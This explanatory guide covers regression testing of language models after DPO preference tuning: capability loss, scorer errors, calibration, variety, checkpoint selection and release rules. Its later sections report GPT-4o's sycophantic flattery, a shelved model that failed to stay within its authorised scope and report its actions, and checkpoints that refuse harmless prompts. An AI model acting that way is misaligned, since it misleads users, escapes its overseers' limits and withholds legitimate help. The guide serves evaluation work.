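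Extraction may have survived because its content was familiar. At least 81 of its 160 items used a combination of company and section that also appears in the filings behind the pairs, while routing had no such overlap. Yuan suggests another explanation, that a task degrades more the further its format is from the style preferred in most pairs. The routing task requires a single label, while the chosen answers in the style pairs run to about 200 words, and routing was the worst-hit task with all eight seeds. The model had also learned the five labels recently, from 130 examples in SFT, and a recently learned convention might be easier to disturb. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

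The probability of the correct answers was also an unreliable guide to how many points each task lost. It fell per token by about 14% for extraction, 65% for tool calls and 77% for routing. Routing lost more than eight times as many points as tool calls, even though the two had similar drops in probability. A correct token can lose much of its probability and still be the most likely one, especially in JSON, where the format leaves few alternatives.

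### Routing during training

Yuan also tested intermediate checkpoints and split the routing failures into format breaks, where the output does not start with one of the five labels, and content errors, where the label is valid but wrong for the query. The table gives averages over the eight seeds.

| Preference margin | Right | Format break | Content error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (step 20) | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
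| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 (step 180) | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Most of the damage occurred at margins between about 1 and 3. The format errors in that range were mostly invented labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2, which have the right capitals and underscores but which the receiving program can't use.

After that, accuracy rose by about 5 points because format breaks fell by 9 points while content errors, in which the model chose the wrong label, rose by 4. Someone watching only total accuracy might think the model was recovering and miss the increase in wrong labels.

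Final accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% depending on the seed, so a single run could have shown a loss of anywhere from 17 to 45 points. The best stopping point also differed by task. Between step 20 and the end of training, the average fell from 85.2% to 63.6% for routing but rose from 91.9% to 95.2% for tool calls. A team that tests only the last checkpoint would miss this tradeoff.

### A collapse caused by the scorer

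In a pilot run, extraction also appeared to collapse at a margin of about 3, mainly because strict string matching rejected shortened section labels. It put accuracy at 55.0%, but 69 of the 72 answers it marked wrong had the right company, date and section, with the section written as, for example, "1" instead of "Item 1" or "7A" instead of "Item 7A". Counting those 69 as correct raises accuracy to 98.1%. The eight-seed averages given earlier, 61.6% and 98.8%, come from the same stage of the main runs and show a similar gap.

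The change of form was mostly temporary. At that stage it affected an average of 37% of extraction answers, ranging from 3% to 77% across seeds. By the end of training it affected 9%.

The error could easily have led to the false conclusion that tuning destroys any capability missing from the preference pairs. With strict matching, the two tasks without pairs would have scored about 62% and 59% at that point, while tool calls, which had pairs, would have scored about 89%.

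The revised scorer puts each answer into the first category that fits:

1. The output breaks the required format.
2. It matches the correct answer exactly.
3. It matches once both are in a common form.
4. It is wrong.

Categories 2 and 3 count as correct. Only extraction has a rule for category 3. That rule applies only to the section field, where it keeps the number and any letter and ignores an added title.

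A rule written after seeing the failures can also mark real mistakes as correct. If this one had ignored the letter, it would have accepted "Item 7" for "Item 7A", which is a different section. Yuan reduced the risk by freezing the rule before the main runs and applying it to the baseline too. Two of the eight main runs reused the pilot seeds, but the other six give the same three results on their own.

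The study has a single author and covers one small model and three tasks from one field. GPT-4o-mini wrote the style pairs, whose better and worse answers are unusually easy to tell apart. Training changed only small adapters in 8 of the model's 32 layers, or 0.034% of its parameters. No run left out the extra term in the loss function, so it is unclear which part of the training caused the damage. The study shows that tuning can severely damage a capability outside the preference pairs, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

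### Studies that found smaller losses

Broader evaluations of DPO usually look less alarming. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and three related methods on 13 benchmarks, using a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and about 63,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. When DPO followed SFT, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 60.9% to 59.9%.

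Another experiment started from a version of Mistral that already followed instructions and compared DPO with further SFT. The DPO model averaged 70.3% on seven reasoning tests, against 69.3% for the SFT model, and scored much higher on TruthfulQA (68.2% against 49.5%). But it scored only 33.6% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, against 37.7% for the SFT model. The average printed beside these scores shows almost no difference (67.19 against 67.21) because it covers only two question-answering tests. Part of the mathematics gap could be a gain from SFT rather than a loss from DPO, because the SFT model was also trained beyond the starting model.

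Xiao and colleagues give scores before and after ordinary DPO for four models. They were testing whether their own method, which trims both answers in a pair to equal length, increases the alignment tax, but the scores also show the tax from DPO alone.

| Starting model | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 58.1 → 59.8 | 34.3 → 29.3 |
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | 63.0 → 65.9 | 50.8 → 53.6 |
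| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.3 → 70.1 | 75.9 → 77.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 68.8 → 64.3 | 48.9 → 41.9 |

The average score rose for three of the four models. Mistral's higher average hid a 5-point loss in mathematics, which was offset by gains of 7.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on a set of science questions. Gemma's scores fell in mathematics and on average. The two Llama models improved on both measures, so DPO on general-purpose pairs does not always cause a loss.

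The type of test probably explains much of the contrast with routing. Most of these benchmarks are multiple choice, and the usual software compares the probabilities of the listed options without having the model write anything, so the model cannot invent a label. GSM8K requires a written answer, and it shows losses that the averages hide. Many benchmark prompts also contain worked examples, up to 25 in the tests that Xiao and colleagues ran, which show the kind of answer expected.

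The pairs also differ, since UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request, while more than two thirds of the filings model's pairs rewarded one style of long prose. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) links the loss of general abilities to three features of a pair: how strongly the baseline already favours one answer, how much the answers differ in length, and how closely the pair's wording resembles general text. Filtering out pairs that were risky by these measures reportedly preserved general abilities without weakening the alignment. Two datasets of the same size could therefore damage general abilities to very different degrees.

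A good benchmark average is thus weak evidence for a product that depends on exact labels or correct arguments.

### What to test

The table lists abilities that preference pairs often leave out. The last column gives a second result that helps to locate the problem.

| Ability | Main measure | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Accuracy on the same questions in each language | Share of answers in the wrong language |
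| Long documents | Accuracy by length of input and position of the answer | Accuracy when the model gets only the relevant page |
| Tool calls | Share with the right tool, and with the right value for each argument | Calls made when no tool was needed |
| Strict formats | Share of outputs that the receiving program can read | Accuracy among the readable outputs |
| Factual recall | Shares of answers that are right, wrong and declined | Results for common and rare facts |
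| Calibration | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence |
| Variety | Average difference in meaning between answers to one prompt | The same measure among correct answers only |

For languages and long documents, the most important comparison is with an easier version of the same item. If accuracy falls by 6 points in Japanese and by 5 on the same questions in English, most of the loss is not specific to Japanese. If a model fails a question about a 200-page contract but answers it correctly when given the right page, it can still process the text but has trouble finding it.

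Published results on multilingual and long-document abilities are mixed. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, DPO barely changed Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over 29 languages, though the average could hide a large loss in one of them. The Nanbeige model became more accurate on long documents during its second stage of preference tuning, but the long-context scores of Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3 fell during its later training.

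The filings model provides the clearest evidence on tool calls and strict formats, and its results show why each part of the output needs its own score. A single tool-call score would have combined the wrong ticker symbols with the few calls to the wrong tool, although the two faults probably need different training data.

### Factual recall and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gaps:

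$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\bigr|.$$

If a group of answers has an average confidence of 90% but only 60% are right, its gap is 0.30, and that gap is weighted by the group's share of all answers.

A tester can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, or by asking it to state a percentage. The two measures may disagree, so the tester should check whichever one the product uses. Users see only the stated percentage, while software that sends doubtful answers to a person may rely on the token probabilities.

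*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses token probabilities to compare five models before and after all their post-training, on 22,267 factual questions. The table gives accuracy, the share of answers with at least 95% confidence that were wrong (calculated from the paper's counts), and expected calibration error (ECE).

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong among confident answers | ECE |
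|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Highly confident answers were wrong about 3% of the time before post-training and 10% to 25% of the time afterwards. Questions about fairly obscure subjects produced the most confident errors.

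These figures include the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning as well as any preference tuning, so a team should not expect changes this large from DPO alone. There is still a theoretical reason to expect some change. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that DPO trains a model to rank two answers, and its loss does not require an answer's probability to match its chance of being right. Widening the margin between the two answers can push probabilities towards the extremes.

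An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. They trained Mistral-7B for several passes over the data, both with ordinary DPO and with a version that limits how far the margin can grow when the model is uncertain. The limit reduced confident errors by up to 35%, with similar results on general reasoning tests. This links confident errors to margin growth but does not show how many of them DPO introduced. A team can find that out only by measuring its own checkpoints from before and after DPO.

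### Variety of answers

Variety matters when users ask for ideas, stories or alternative solutions. A test that scores each answer on its own cannot detect a loss of variety, because each answer may be good even if the model gives nearly the same one every time.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks. They embedded each answer and measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt. Olmo 3's Instruct line answers directly, and its Think line reasons first.

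| Change in variety, in % of the pretrained model's | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 |

A regression test compares DPO with the checkpoint just before it, which makes the losses larger than when they are measured against the original variety. Instruct had 62% of the original variety left after SFT, and DPO cut that by 23 percentage points, a 37% loss. Think had 38% left, and DPO cut that by about a tenth. The two model lines used much the same prompts for DPO but different answers, and Think had less variety left to lose, so the effect of DPO on variety depends heavily on the model's earlier training. Switching off Think's reasoning did not restore the variety.

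*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) found a drop at every stage, including DPO, in the older OLMo-2-7B. It used a different measure, based on how surprising each new answer is to a language model given the earlier ones as context.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. On a story-writing task, the Think models used much more varied words and phrases than the pretrained model, but their stories became far more alike in meaning. Counting distinct words would have shown an improvement. Judging stories individually would have shown one too, since the final model's stories won over 97% of comparisons with the pretrained model's.

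Some loss of variety is welcome because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so the acceptable answers had become more alike. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the drop came from removing wrong programs.

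### Lost ability or changed habit

When a score falls, the model may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may still be able to do it but answer differently by default. A better prompt may correct the default behaviour but cannot restore a lost ability. Here are invented results for a labelling task with 200 items.

| Condition | Baseline right | Tuned checkpoint right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
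| Ordinary prompt | 186 | 126 | 60 |
| Software allows only valid labels | 188 | 140 | 48 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 188 | 172 | 16 |

Both checkpoints go through every condition because examples and constraints can help any model. Here, restricting the output to valid labels closes only 12 items of the 60-item gap, so invalid labels were a small part of the problem. Adding worked examples closes 44. The tuned checkpoint can evidently still do most of the task when the prompt shows what is wanted.

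Worked examples can also teach a task from scratch. Five examples might be enough to explain what five labels mean, so recovered performance may show only that the model can learn the labels, not that it remembered them. This is less of a problem for factual recall, as long as the examples do not contain answers to the test questions.

To restrict the output, the software blocks every token that could not lead to a valid answer. One can estimate what this would have done for the routing task without running it. If the model always takes its most probable token, the restriction does not change a label that was already valid, so it could repair only the format breaks. At the final checkpoint these were 10.6% of answers. Even if every one of them had become correct, accuracy would have risen from 63.6% to 74.2%, still almost 20 points below the baseline. Wrong labels therefore account for at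 least 19 of the 30 points lost. (Those errors could still reflect a habit, for example if the model now overuses one label, so the tester should list which labels replace which.)

The chat template can also trigger a habit. Huang and colleagues repeated their test on three post-trained models without the template, using the same plain prompts they had given the pretrained models.

| Confident errors | Pretrained | Post-trained, with template | Post-trained, without template |
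|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts do not support this. Without the template, only 51% of the increase remained in Mistral, 34% in Qwen and 15% in Llama. The weights still matter, since each model made at least four times as many confident errors as before. A plain prompt is also unusual for a chat model and might lower its confidence for that reason alone.

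*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trained an adapter for the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B on UltraFeedback and traced much of its effect to interpretable features inside the model that represent style and presentation. The tuning also made the model's text less coherent, and switching off the style features partly restored coherence.

Sampling several answers per item shows whether the model can still produce a correct one. The measure is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right, the estimate for an item is

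$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

All the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved 94–97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16), but their single-attempt accuracy varied widely, with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. The pretrained model could already solve nearly all the problems, but not reliably. If preference tuning lowers single-attempt accuracy but leaves pass@16 unchanged, the model has probably become less reliable without losing the ability.

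This test is useless when the right answer is easy to guess. With five labels, 16 random guesses would include the right one on 97% of items. It works best for answers that are hard to guess, such as numbers or programs that have to pass tests.

A tuned model that fails every attempt may still have the ability, because its answers may be nearly identical. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong, the model kept giving the same wrong answer on 68% of the questions. In such cases, providing worked examples or rewording the question is more informative than sampling another ten answers.

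## Deciding whether to keep the checkpoint

After testing, the team has a list of gains and losses for each saved checkpoint and must either release a checkpoint or keep the baseline. In the invented example, the team is comparing the checkpoint tested so far, saved late in the training run, with one saved earlier. The late checkpoint wins 58% of preference comparisons against the baseline, and the early one wins 55%.

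### Why the preference margin cannot choose

The preference margin, which training software already logs, is a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep. It tends to rise for as long as training continues, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest margin would usually mean keeping the last one, even if the model had lost capabilities. In Yuan's filings model, the margin rose from 0.75 to 6.73 while accuracy on routing fell from 85% to 64%.

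The margin is even less useful for comparing runs with different values of $\beta$. DPO comes from an objective that rewards good answers and penalises drift from the baseline. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for an answer, the best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For the two answers in a pair, this means

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}, \qquad \delta_{\text{ref}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

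where $\Delta r$ is the extra reward for the chosen answer. If $\delta_{\text{ref}} \le -\Delta r/\beta$, DPO can minimise its loss while the model still prefers the rejected answer, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out.

Suppose the baseline was 100 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one, so $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is about −4.6, and suppose $\Delta r$ is 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.4, and the best policy is about 220 times as likely to write the chosen answer. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the right-hand side is −2.6, and the best policy is still about 14 times as likely to write the rejected answer. Both policies have a margin of exactly 1, because the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log ratio. You therefore can't tell from the margins alone which policy is more likely to write the chosen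 answer.

### A sweep of β in three models

*Capability Traps in DPO*, a 2026 paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, tested three open models across many training settings. In one of them, logic got sharply worse as the preference score rose. A preprint from the same year, under another title, gives details of what is probably the same study. Both cover three open models and the same kinds of task, but they differ on which abilities suffered lasting damage, so the match is not certain.

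In the preprint, the researchers ran DPO on seven-billion-parameter versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. They tried 13 values of $\beta$, starting each run from the pretrained model. They scored the models on logic, arithmetic, formatting, sycophancy and negation by how much more probability the model assigned to the right answer to a fixed question than to a wrong one.

In Llama, the correlation between the preference margin and the logic score was −0.91, so a team that chose the run with the highest margin would have gotten one of the lowest logic scores. Another model showed no correlation that strong. Mistral preferred the right answers in logic only when $\beta$ was close to 0.01, and at the edges of that range the result depended on the random seed, while Qwen changed smoothly with $\beta$.

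The researchers also trained some models at a high $\beta$ for 200 steps and then at a lower one for another 200. Some of the damage from the first 200 steps remained, even compared with a model that ended at the same $\beta$ without the high-$\beta$ phase. The preprint reports lasting losses in logic and format, while the ICML paper's summary lists mathematics and formatting. A team therefore can't count on undoing damage by changing $\beta$ and continuing to train.

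There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the correlation of −0.91. Each ability had only two to four test questions, so a few different questions could have changed the result, even though the 95% interval with 13 settings would run from about −0.97 to −0.72. It was also a striking result among many possible pairings of model and ability, some of which will correlate strongly by chance. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change, so a logic score that fell by a hundredth of a point as the margin grew could also produce −0.91. The preprint elsewhere describes Llama's logic as "frozen", which is hard to reconcile with a sharp fall. Finally, if the study's margin includes the factor $\beta$, as the usual one does, part of its variation across the sweep is just a change of scale.

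The preprint also treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger pressure on the model to follow the preferences, but in the usual derivation a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the baseline. The gradient for each pair also contains $\beta$ as a factor, which could make the first steps larger when $\beta$ is large. However, the optimiser in these runs (AdamW) rescales its steps and cancels most of that effect, so it is unclear which of the 13 runs moved furthest from where they started. A team can measure this drift directly in its own runs, for example by averaging the log ratio over answers that the tuned model writes.

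Yuan's experiment is probably better evidence against choosing by margin, because it used eight seeds and scored answers the model wrote. The sweep mainly adds that results can depend on the seed and the order of training, so a setting that looks good in one run may not look good in the next.

### Writing the rule before seeing the results

If the team cannot choose using the margin, it might try combining its test results into one score. In the invented example, the late checkpoint's win rate is 8 points above an even 50%, but it refuses 6 points more harmless prompts and loses 4 points in mathematics. With equal weights, its total is −2. The early checkpoint gains 5 points in win rate and loses 1 on each of the other two measures, for a total of +3. But if a point of win rate counts three times as much as a point on the other measures, the late checkpoint scores higher, 14 to 13. Nobody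 knows the right weight, and choosing it after seeing the results amounts to choosing the checkpoint directly.

A better approach is to write an acceptance rule first, and to treat different results differently.

Some losses should block a release no matter what else improves. For the invented assistant, the team could require that a new checkpoint give no more unsafe answers to harmful requests than the baseline, and never refuse to say which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. No test can prove that a model will never do something, so the team has to write each limit as an observable result. For example, the second limit could be "no refusals on 300 independent prompts about mixing cleaning products". Meeting it would show, with 95% confidence, that the true refusal rate on such prompts is below about 1%.

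In most categories, a small loss is acceptable if the model improves overall, so each of these categories has a tolerance, the largest loss allowed. Even a large gain in chat does not justify a mathematics loss beyond the tolerance, and unused tolerance in one category doesn't carry over to another.

The team can freely trade the remaining measures against each other. These might include tone, headings, speed and the number of thinking tokens, provided that accuracy doesn't drop. They also include the win rate, though the team should require some minimum gain, because every new checkpoint may have failures that the suite doesn't cover. With 400 comparisons, a win rate of 55% has a 95% interval of about 50–60%, which is barely enough to show that users would prefer the new model.

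A fixed rule will sometimes reject a checkpoint that most people would call better, and the team may have good reasons to override the rule. If it does, it should record a waiver, with the reasons and the name of the person who approved it, and leave the tolerance unchanged. If the tolerance was too strict, the team can loosen it for the next round, before it has results that could bias the decision.

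### Setting a tolerance from use and harm

A tolerance of 3 points sounds small, but what it means depends on how many people ask such questions and what happens when the answer is wrong. Suppose users send the assistant 40,000 mathematics questions a month. If they are about as hard as the suite, a 3-point loss means 1,200 more wrong answers a month. If one user in ten acts on the answer without checking it, 120 people a month will act on a mistake that the baseline would not have made. (These numbers are invented too.)

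The team can work in the other direction as well. If $N$ is the number of requests per month, $q$ the share of failures that do harm, and $H$ the largest number of additional harmful failures that the team would accept, the tolerance is

$$t = \frac{H}{Nq}.$$

With $H = 40$, $N = 40{,}000$ and $q = 0.1$, the tolerance is 1 point. At the rate of changed answers in the invented example, testing for a 1-point loss takes about 7,400 items, which may be more than the team can run. In that case, the team should say that it can't test for the loss it cares about. It should not raise the tolerance to 3 points because the suite can detect a loss of that size, since the tolerance is meant to reflect how much loss is acceptable.

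The severity of failures matters as much as the number of failures. A wrong argument in a tool call might send a payment to the wrong account, while a clumsy sentence in an email wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Even if both happen equally often, tool-call errors need a much smaller tolerance, or a hard limit.

The right tolerance also depends on the baseline's failure rate. In the invented example, the baseline refuses 3% of harmless but sensitive prompts, so a 3-point tolerance would let refusals double. In mathematics, the same tolerance would let the error rate rise from 16% to 19%, which users are less likely to notice. When failures are rare, it may be easier to set the tolerance as a ratio first (such as "at most 50% more refusals") and then convert it to points.

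Small accepted losses can also add up. If the team allows each round of tuning to lose up to 2 points in mathematics compared with the previous release, the model could lose 10 points over five rounds while passing every check. To prevent this, the team can also compare each checkpoint with one older release and limit the total loss since then.

### Pass, fail or not enough data

Each category with a tolerance then gets one of three verdicts, based on the 90% interval for the paired change:

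- **Pass:** the whole interval stays within the tolerance for a loss.
- **Fail:** the estimated loss is larger than the tolerance, and the interval excludes zero.
- **Not enough data:** anything else.

It seems reasonable to count the late checkpoint's mathematics result as a failure and use the remaining test items on a better candidate. The best estimate is a 4-point loss, the data make it very unlikely that there was no loss, and the burden of proof is on the new checkpoint. This takes some judgement, because a stricter definition of failure would require the whole interval to lie beyond the 3-point tolerance. The result would then be undecided, since its interval runs from −6.5 to −1.5 and includes losses smaller than 3 points.

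The team should never count a "not enough data" result as a pass because a deadline is near. It can run more items, keep the baseline for now, or leave the category out of the release (for example, by continuing to send mathematics questions to the old model). If it runs more items, it has to decide in advance how many.

### The best of many checkpoints

A training run may leave dozens of checkpoints, and training with several seeds or values of $\beta$ multiplies that number. Picking the checkpoint with the best score inflates that score, which is one reason to keep a held-out suite. The table shows how large this effect can be for a suite on which each measured change has a standard error of 1.3 points. The second column assumes all the checkpoints are equally good. The third assumes every checkpoint has a true loss exactly equal to the tolerance, so none should pass.

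| Checkpoints tested | Average overestimate for the best one | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 5% |
| 2 | 0.7 points | 10% |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 23% |
| 10 | 2.0 points | 40% |
| 20 | 2.4 points | 64% |

With ten candidates, chance alone could make a 3-point loss look like a 1-point loss. These figures assume independent errors, so they are probably more accurate for checkpoints from different seeds than for neighbouring checkpoints from one run.

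The held-out suite gives full protection only if the team tests a single candidate on it. If the team wants a second candidate in reserve, it should choose both before testing and split the 5% error rate between them, which widens each interval. It should not run all ten candidates on the held-out suite and report the winner's interval without adjusting for the other nine.

A team can also select a checkpoint without meaning to. If one run fails and someone starts another with a new seed, the team gets another chance at a good score, even if nobody looks at the first run again. Yuan's eight seeds gave very different routing scores, so a team that kept rerunning could eventually have produced a checkpoint that looked far better than its recipe's typical result. The team can reasonably release that checkpoint if it passes on new items, but cannot claim that its method usually works that well.

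### The rule applied to the two checkpoints

In the invented example, the team has set a tolerance of 3 points for both mathematics and refusals of harmless prompts. It has also agreed to extend the mathematics test once, from 500 items to 1,500, if the result is undecided.

| | Late checkpoint | Early checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparisons won | 58% | 55% |
| Change in harmless prompts refused | +6 points: fail | +1 point, upper bound +2.3: pass |
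| Change in mathematics, 500 items | −4 points: fail | −1 point, lower bound −3.1: not enough data |
| Change in mathematics, 1,500 items | Not run | −1 point, lower bound −2.2: pass |

The late checkpoint fails on two counts. The increase in refusals is clearly too large, because even the lower end of its interval is above 3 points. Running more mathematics items would therefore not make the checkpoint pass, so the team has no reason to do it. The team might still use the checkpoint later by merging it with an earlier one.

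The early checkpoint's first mathematics result misses the tolerance by a tenth of a point. Rounding −3.1 to −3 to let it pass could lead to excusing a larger miss next time. With 1,000 extra items, no rounding is needed, because the estimated loss is still 1 point and the narrower interval now excludes a loss of 3.

The team tested two checkpoints and allowed two sample sizes, which gave it up to four chances to pass. Correcting for this by dividing the 5% error rate by four moves the lower bound from −2.2 to about −2.6, and the checkpoint still passes.

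Before releasing the early checkpoint, someone should look at which harmless prompts it newly refuses. A one-point rise on 400 prompts is a net increase of four refusals, but if all four were among the 50 prompts about medicine doses, refusals on that topic would have risen by 8 points. Fifty prompts are too few to test a 3-point tolerance. The interval in the table implies that about 2.5% of the prompts changed, and at that rate the team would need about 170 prompts per topic for 80% power. The early checkpoint must also meet the hard limits, so it needs its own run on the 300 harmful prompts. If it gave more unsafe answers than the baseline, the rule would reject it too, and users would keep the baseline.

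If it passes, the team gives up 3 points of win rate by choosing it over the late checkpoint. With 1,000 comparisons per checkpoint, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Someone might still prefer the late checkpoint because most conversations are ordinary chat and few users ask about doses or mathematics. That is a fair argument about the size of the tolerances, but it should have been raised when the team set them.

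### Three release decisions

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows the risk of letting user approval outweigh other evidence. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the users' positive response.

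OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling its testers because of results from automated tests and user trials. That seems right, but a vague feeling is also a weak basis for a rule, and a team that lets any tester veto any release will release very little. OpenAI could instead have responded to the testers' doubts by running a specific test. It had no data on the behaviour that worried people, which is "not enough data" under the three verdicts, but it went ahead as if the model had passed.

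User approval was also the wrong test for sycophancy. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the sycophancy, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The results OpenAI looked at in its user trials included the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in them. The 58% win rate in the invented example could be inflated in the same way if the judges share the tastes of the people who labelled the pairs.

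OpenAI could already block a release over its safety tests, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. After the withdrawal, it said it would block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials looked good and the evidence was only qualitative. These are effectively hard limits, although OpenAI gave no numerical thresholds. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

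Alibaba's Qwen team made the opposite decision and accepted a loss it had measured. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for Qwen3-32B, with thinking switched on, after reinforcement learning on reasoning and after each of the two later stages. The first later stage merged the thinking and non-thinking modes into one model, and the second was reinforcement learning on general tasks.

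| Test | After reasoning training | After merging the modes | After general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (preference comparisons) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| ToolUse (in-house test) | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The team suggests that training on a broader range of tasks may have weakened the model on hard problems, and says it accepted this for the sake of versatility. For a general assistant, that looks like a reasonable trade. The model lost less than 3 points on each of the two reasoning tests and gained 12 on following instructions and 22 on tool use. Most of the mathematics loss came from merging the modes, so the general training is probably not the main cause. With thinking switched off, the last stage raised the AIME score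 from 28.5 to 31.0.

The discussion of the trade-off gives neither the largest loss the team would have accepted nor an interval for the changes. Under a 3-point tolerance set in advance, both reasoning losses would probably have counted as undecided. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a fall of 2.4 points is less than one problem. A company that used the model only for programming might have set a smaller tolerance and kept the earlier checkpoint, with equally good reason.

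In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that such gains did not outweigh the failures.

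## Tracing a failure to its cause and repairing it

In the invented example, the late checkpoint's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 6 points higher than the baseline's, and its mathematics score was 4 points lower. Even if the team releases the early checkpoint instead, finding out what went wrong is worthwhile because the next round of tuning will probably use many of the same pairs. The two losses may have one cause or two. If the safety pairs taught the model both to refuse and to think briefly, repairing them could fix both losses. If the chat pairs shortened the thinking, repairing the safety pairs will not restore the mathematics score.

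### The order of diagnosis

The team should first look for a fault in the test, which is the easiest cause to check because it takes no retraining. This means rerunning both checkpoints with identical settings, reading a sample of the failures for scorer errors, and typing a few failed prompts into the product to see whether users would get the same answers.

If the loss is real, the next step is to find the first saved checkpoint that shows it. If the loss persists once it appears, a binary search can find that checkpoint among 16 in four tests. But some losses come and go, as Yuan's format breaks did, so testing a few evenly spaced checkpoints first is safer. Saving checkpoints often early in training also helps, because Yuan's model had already lost more than 8 points on routing by step 20.

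The search should include checkpoints from before preference tuning, because changing the preference pairs is unlikely to repair a loss that was already there. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a three-billion-parameter model that improved in mathematics, coding, chat and other areas after tuning with a variant of DPO, but got worse on RULER, a long-input benchmark. The developers traced the loss to an earlier stage of reasoning training. The preference data may have contributed too, since its examples stopped at 24,000 tokens and the model was meant to handle 128,000.

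In the invented example, both losses were about 1 point at the early checkpoint and grew later. The growth could come from too much training or from faulty preference pairs, since faulty pairs also do more damage the longer training runs.

### Retraining without the safety pairs

To find out whether one part of the data is responsible, the team removes that part and retrains from the baseline with everything else unchanged. The 3,000 safety pairs are the obvious part to remove first, because they reward both refusal and short reasoning. The table lists the four possible outcomes.

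| New refusals of harmless prompts | Thinking length and mathematics | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
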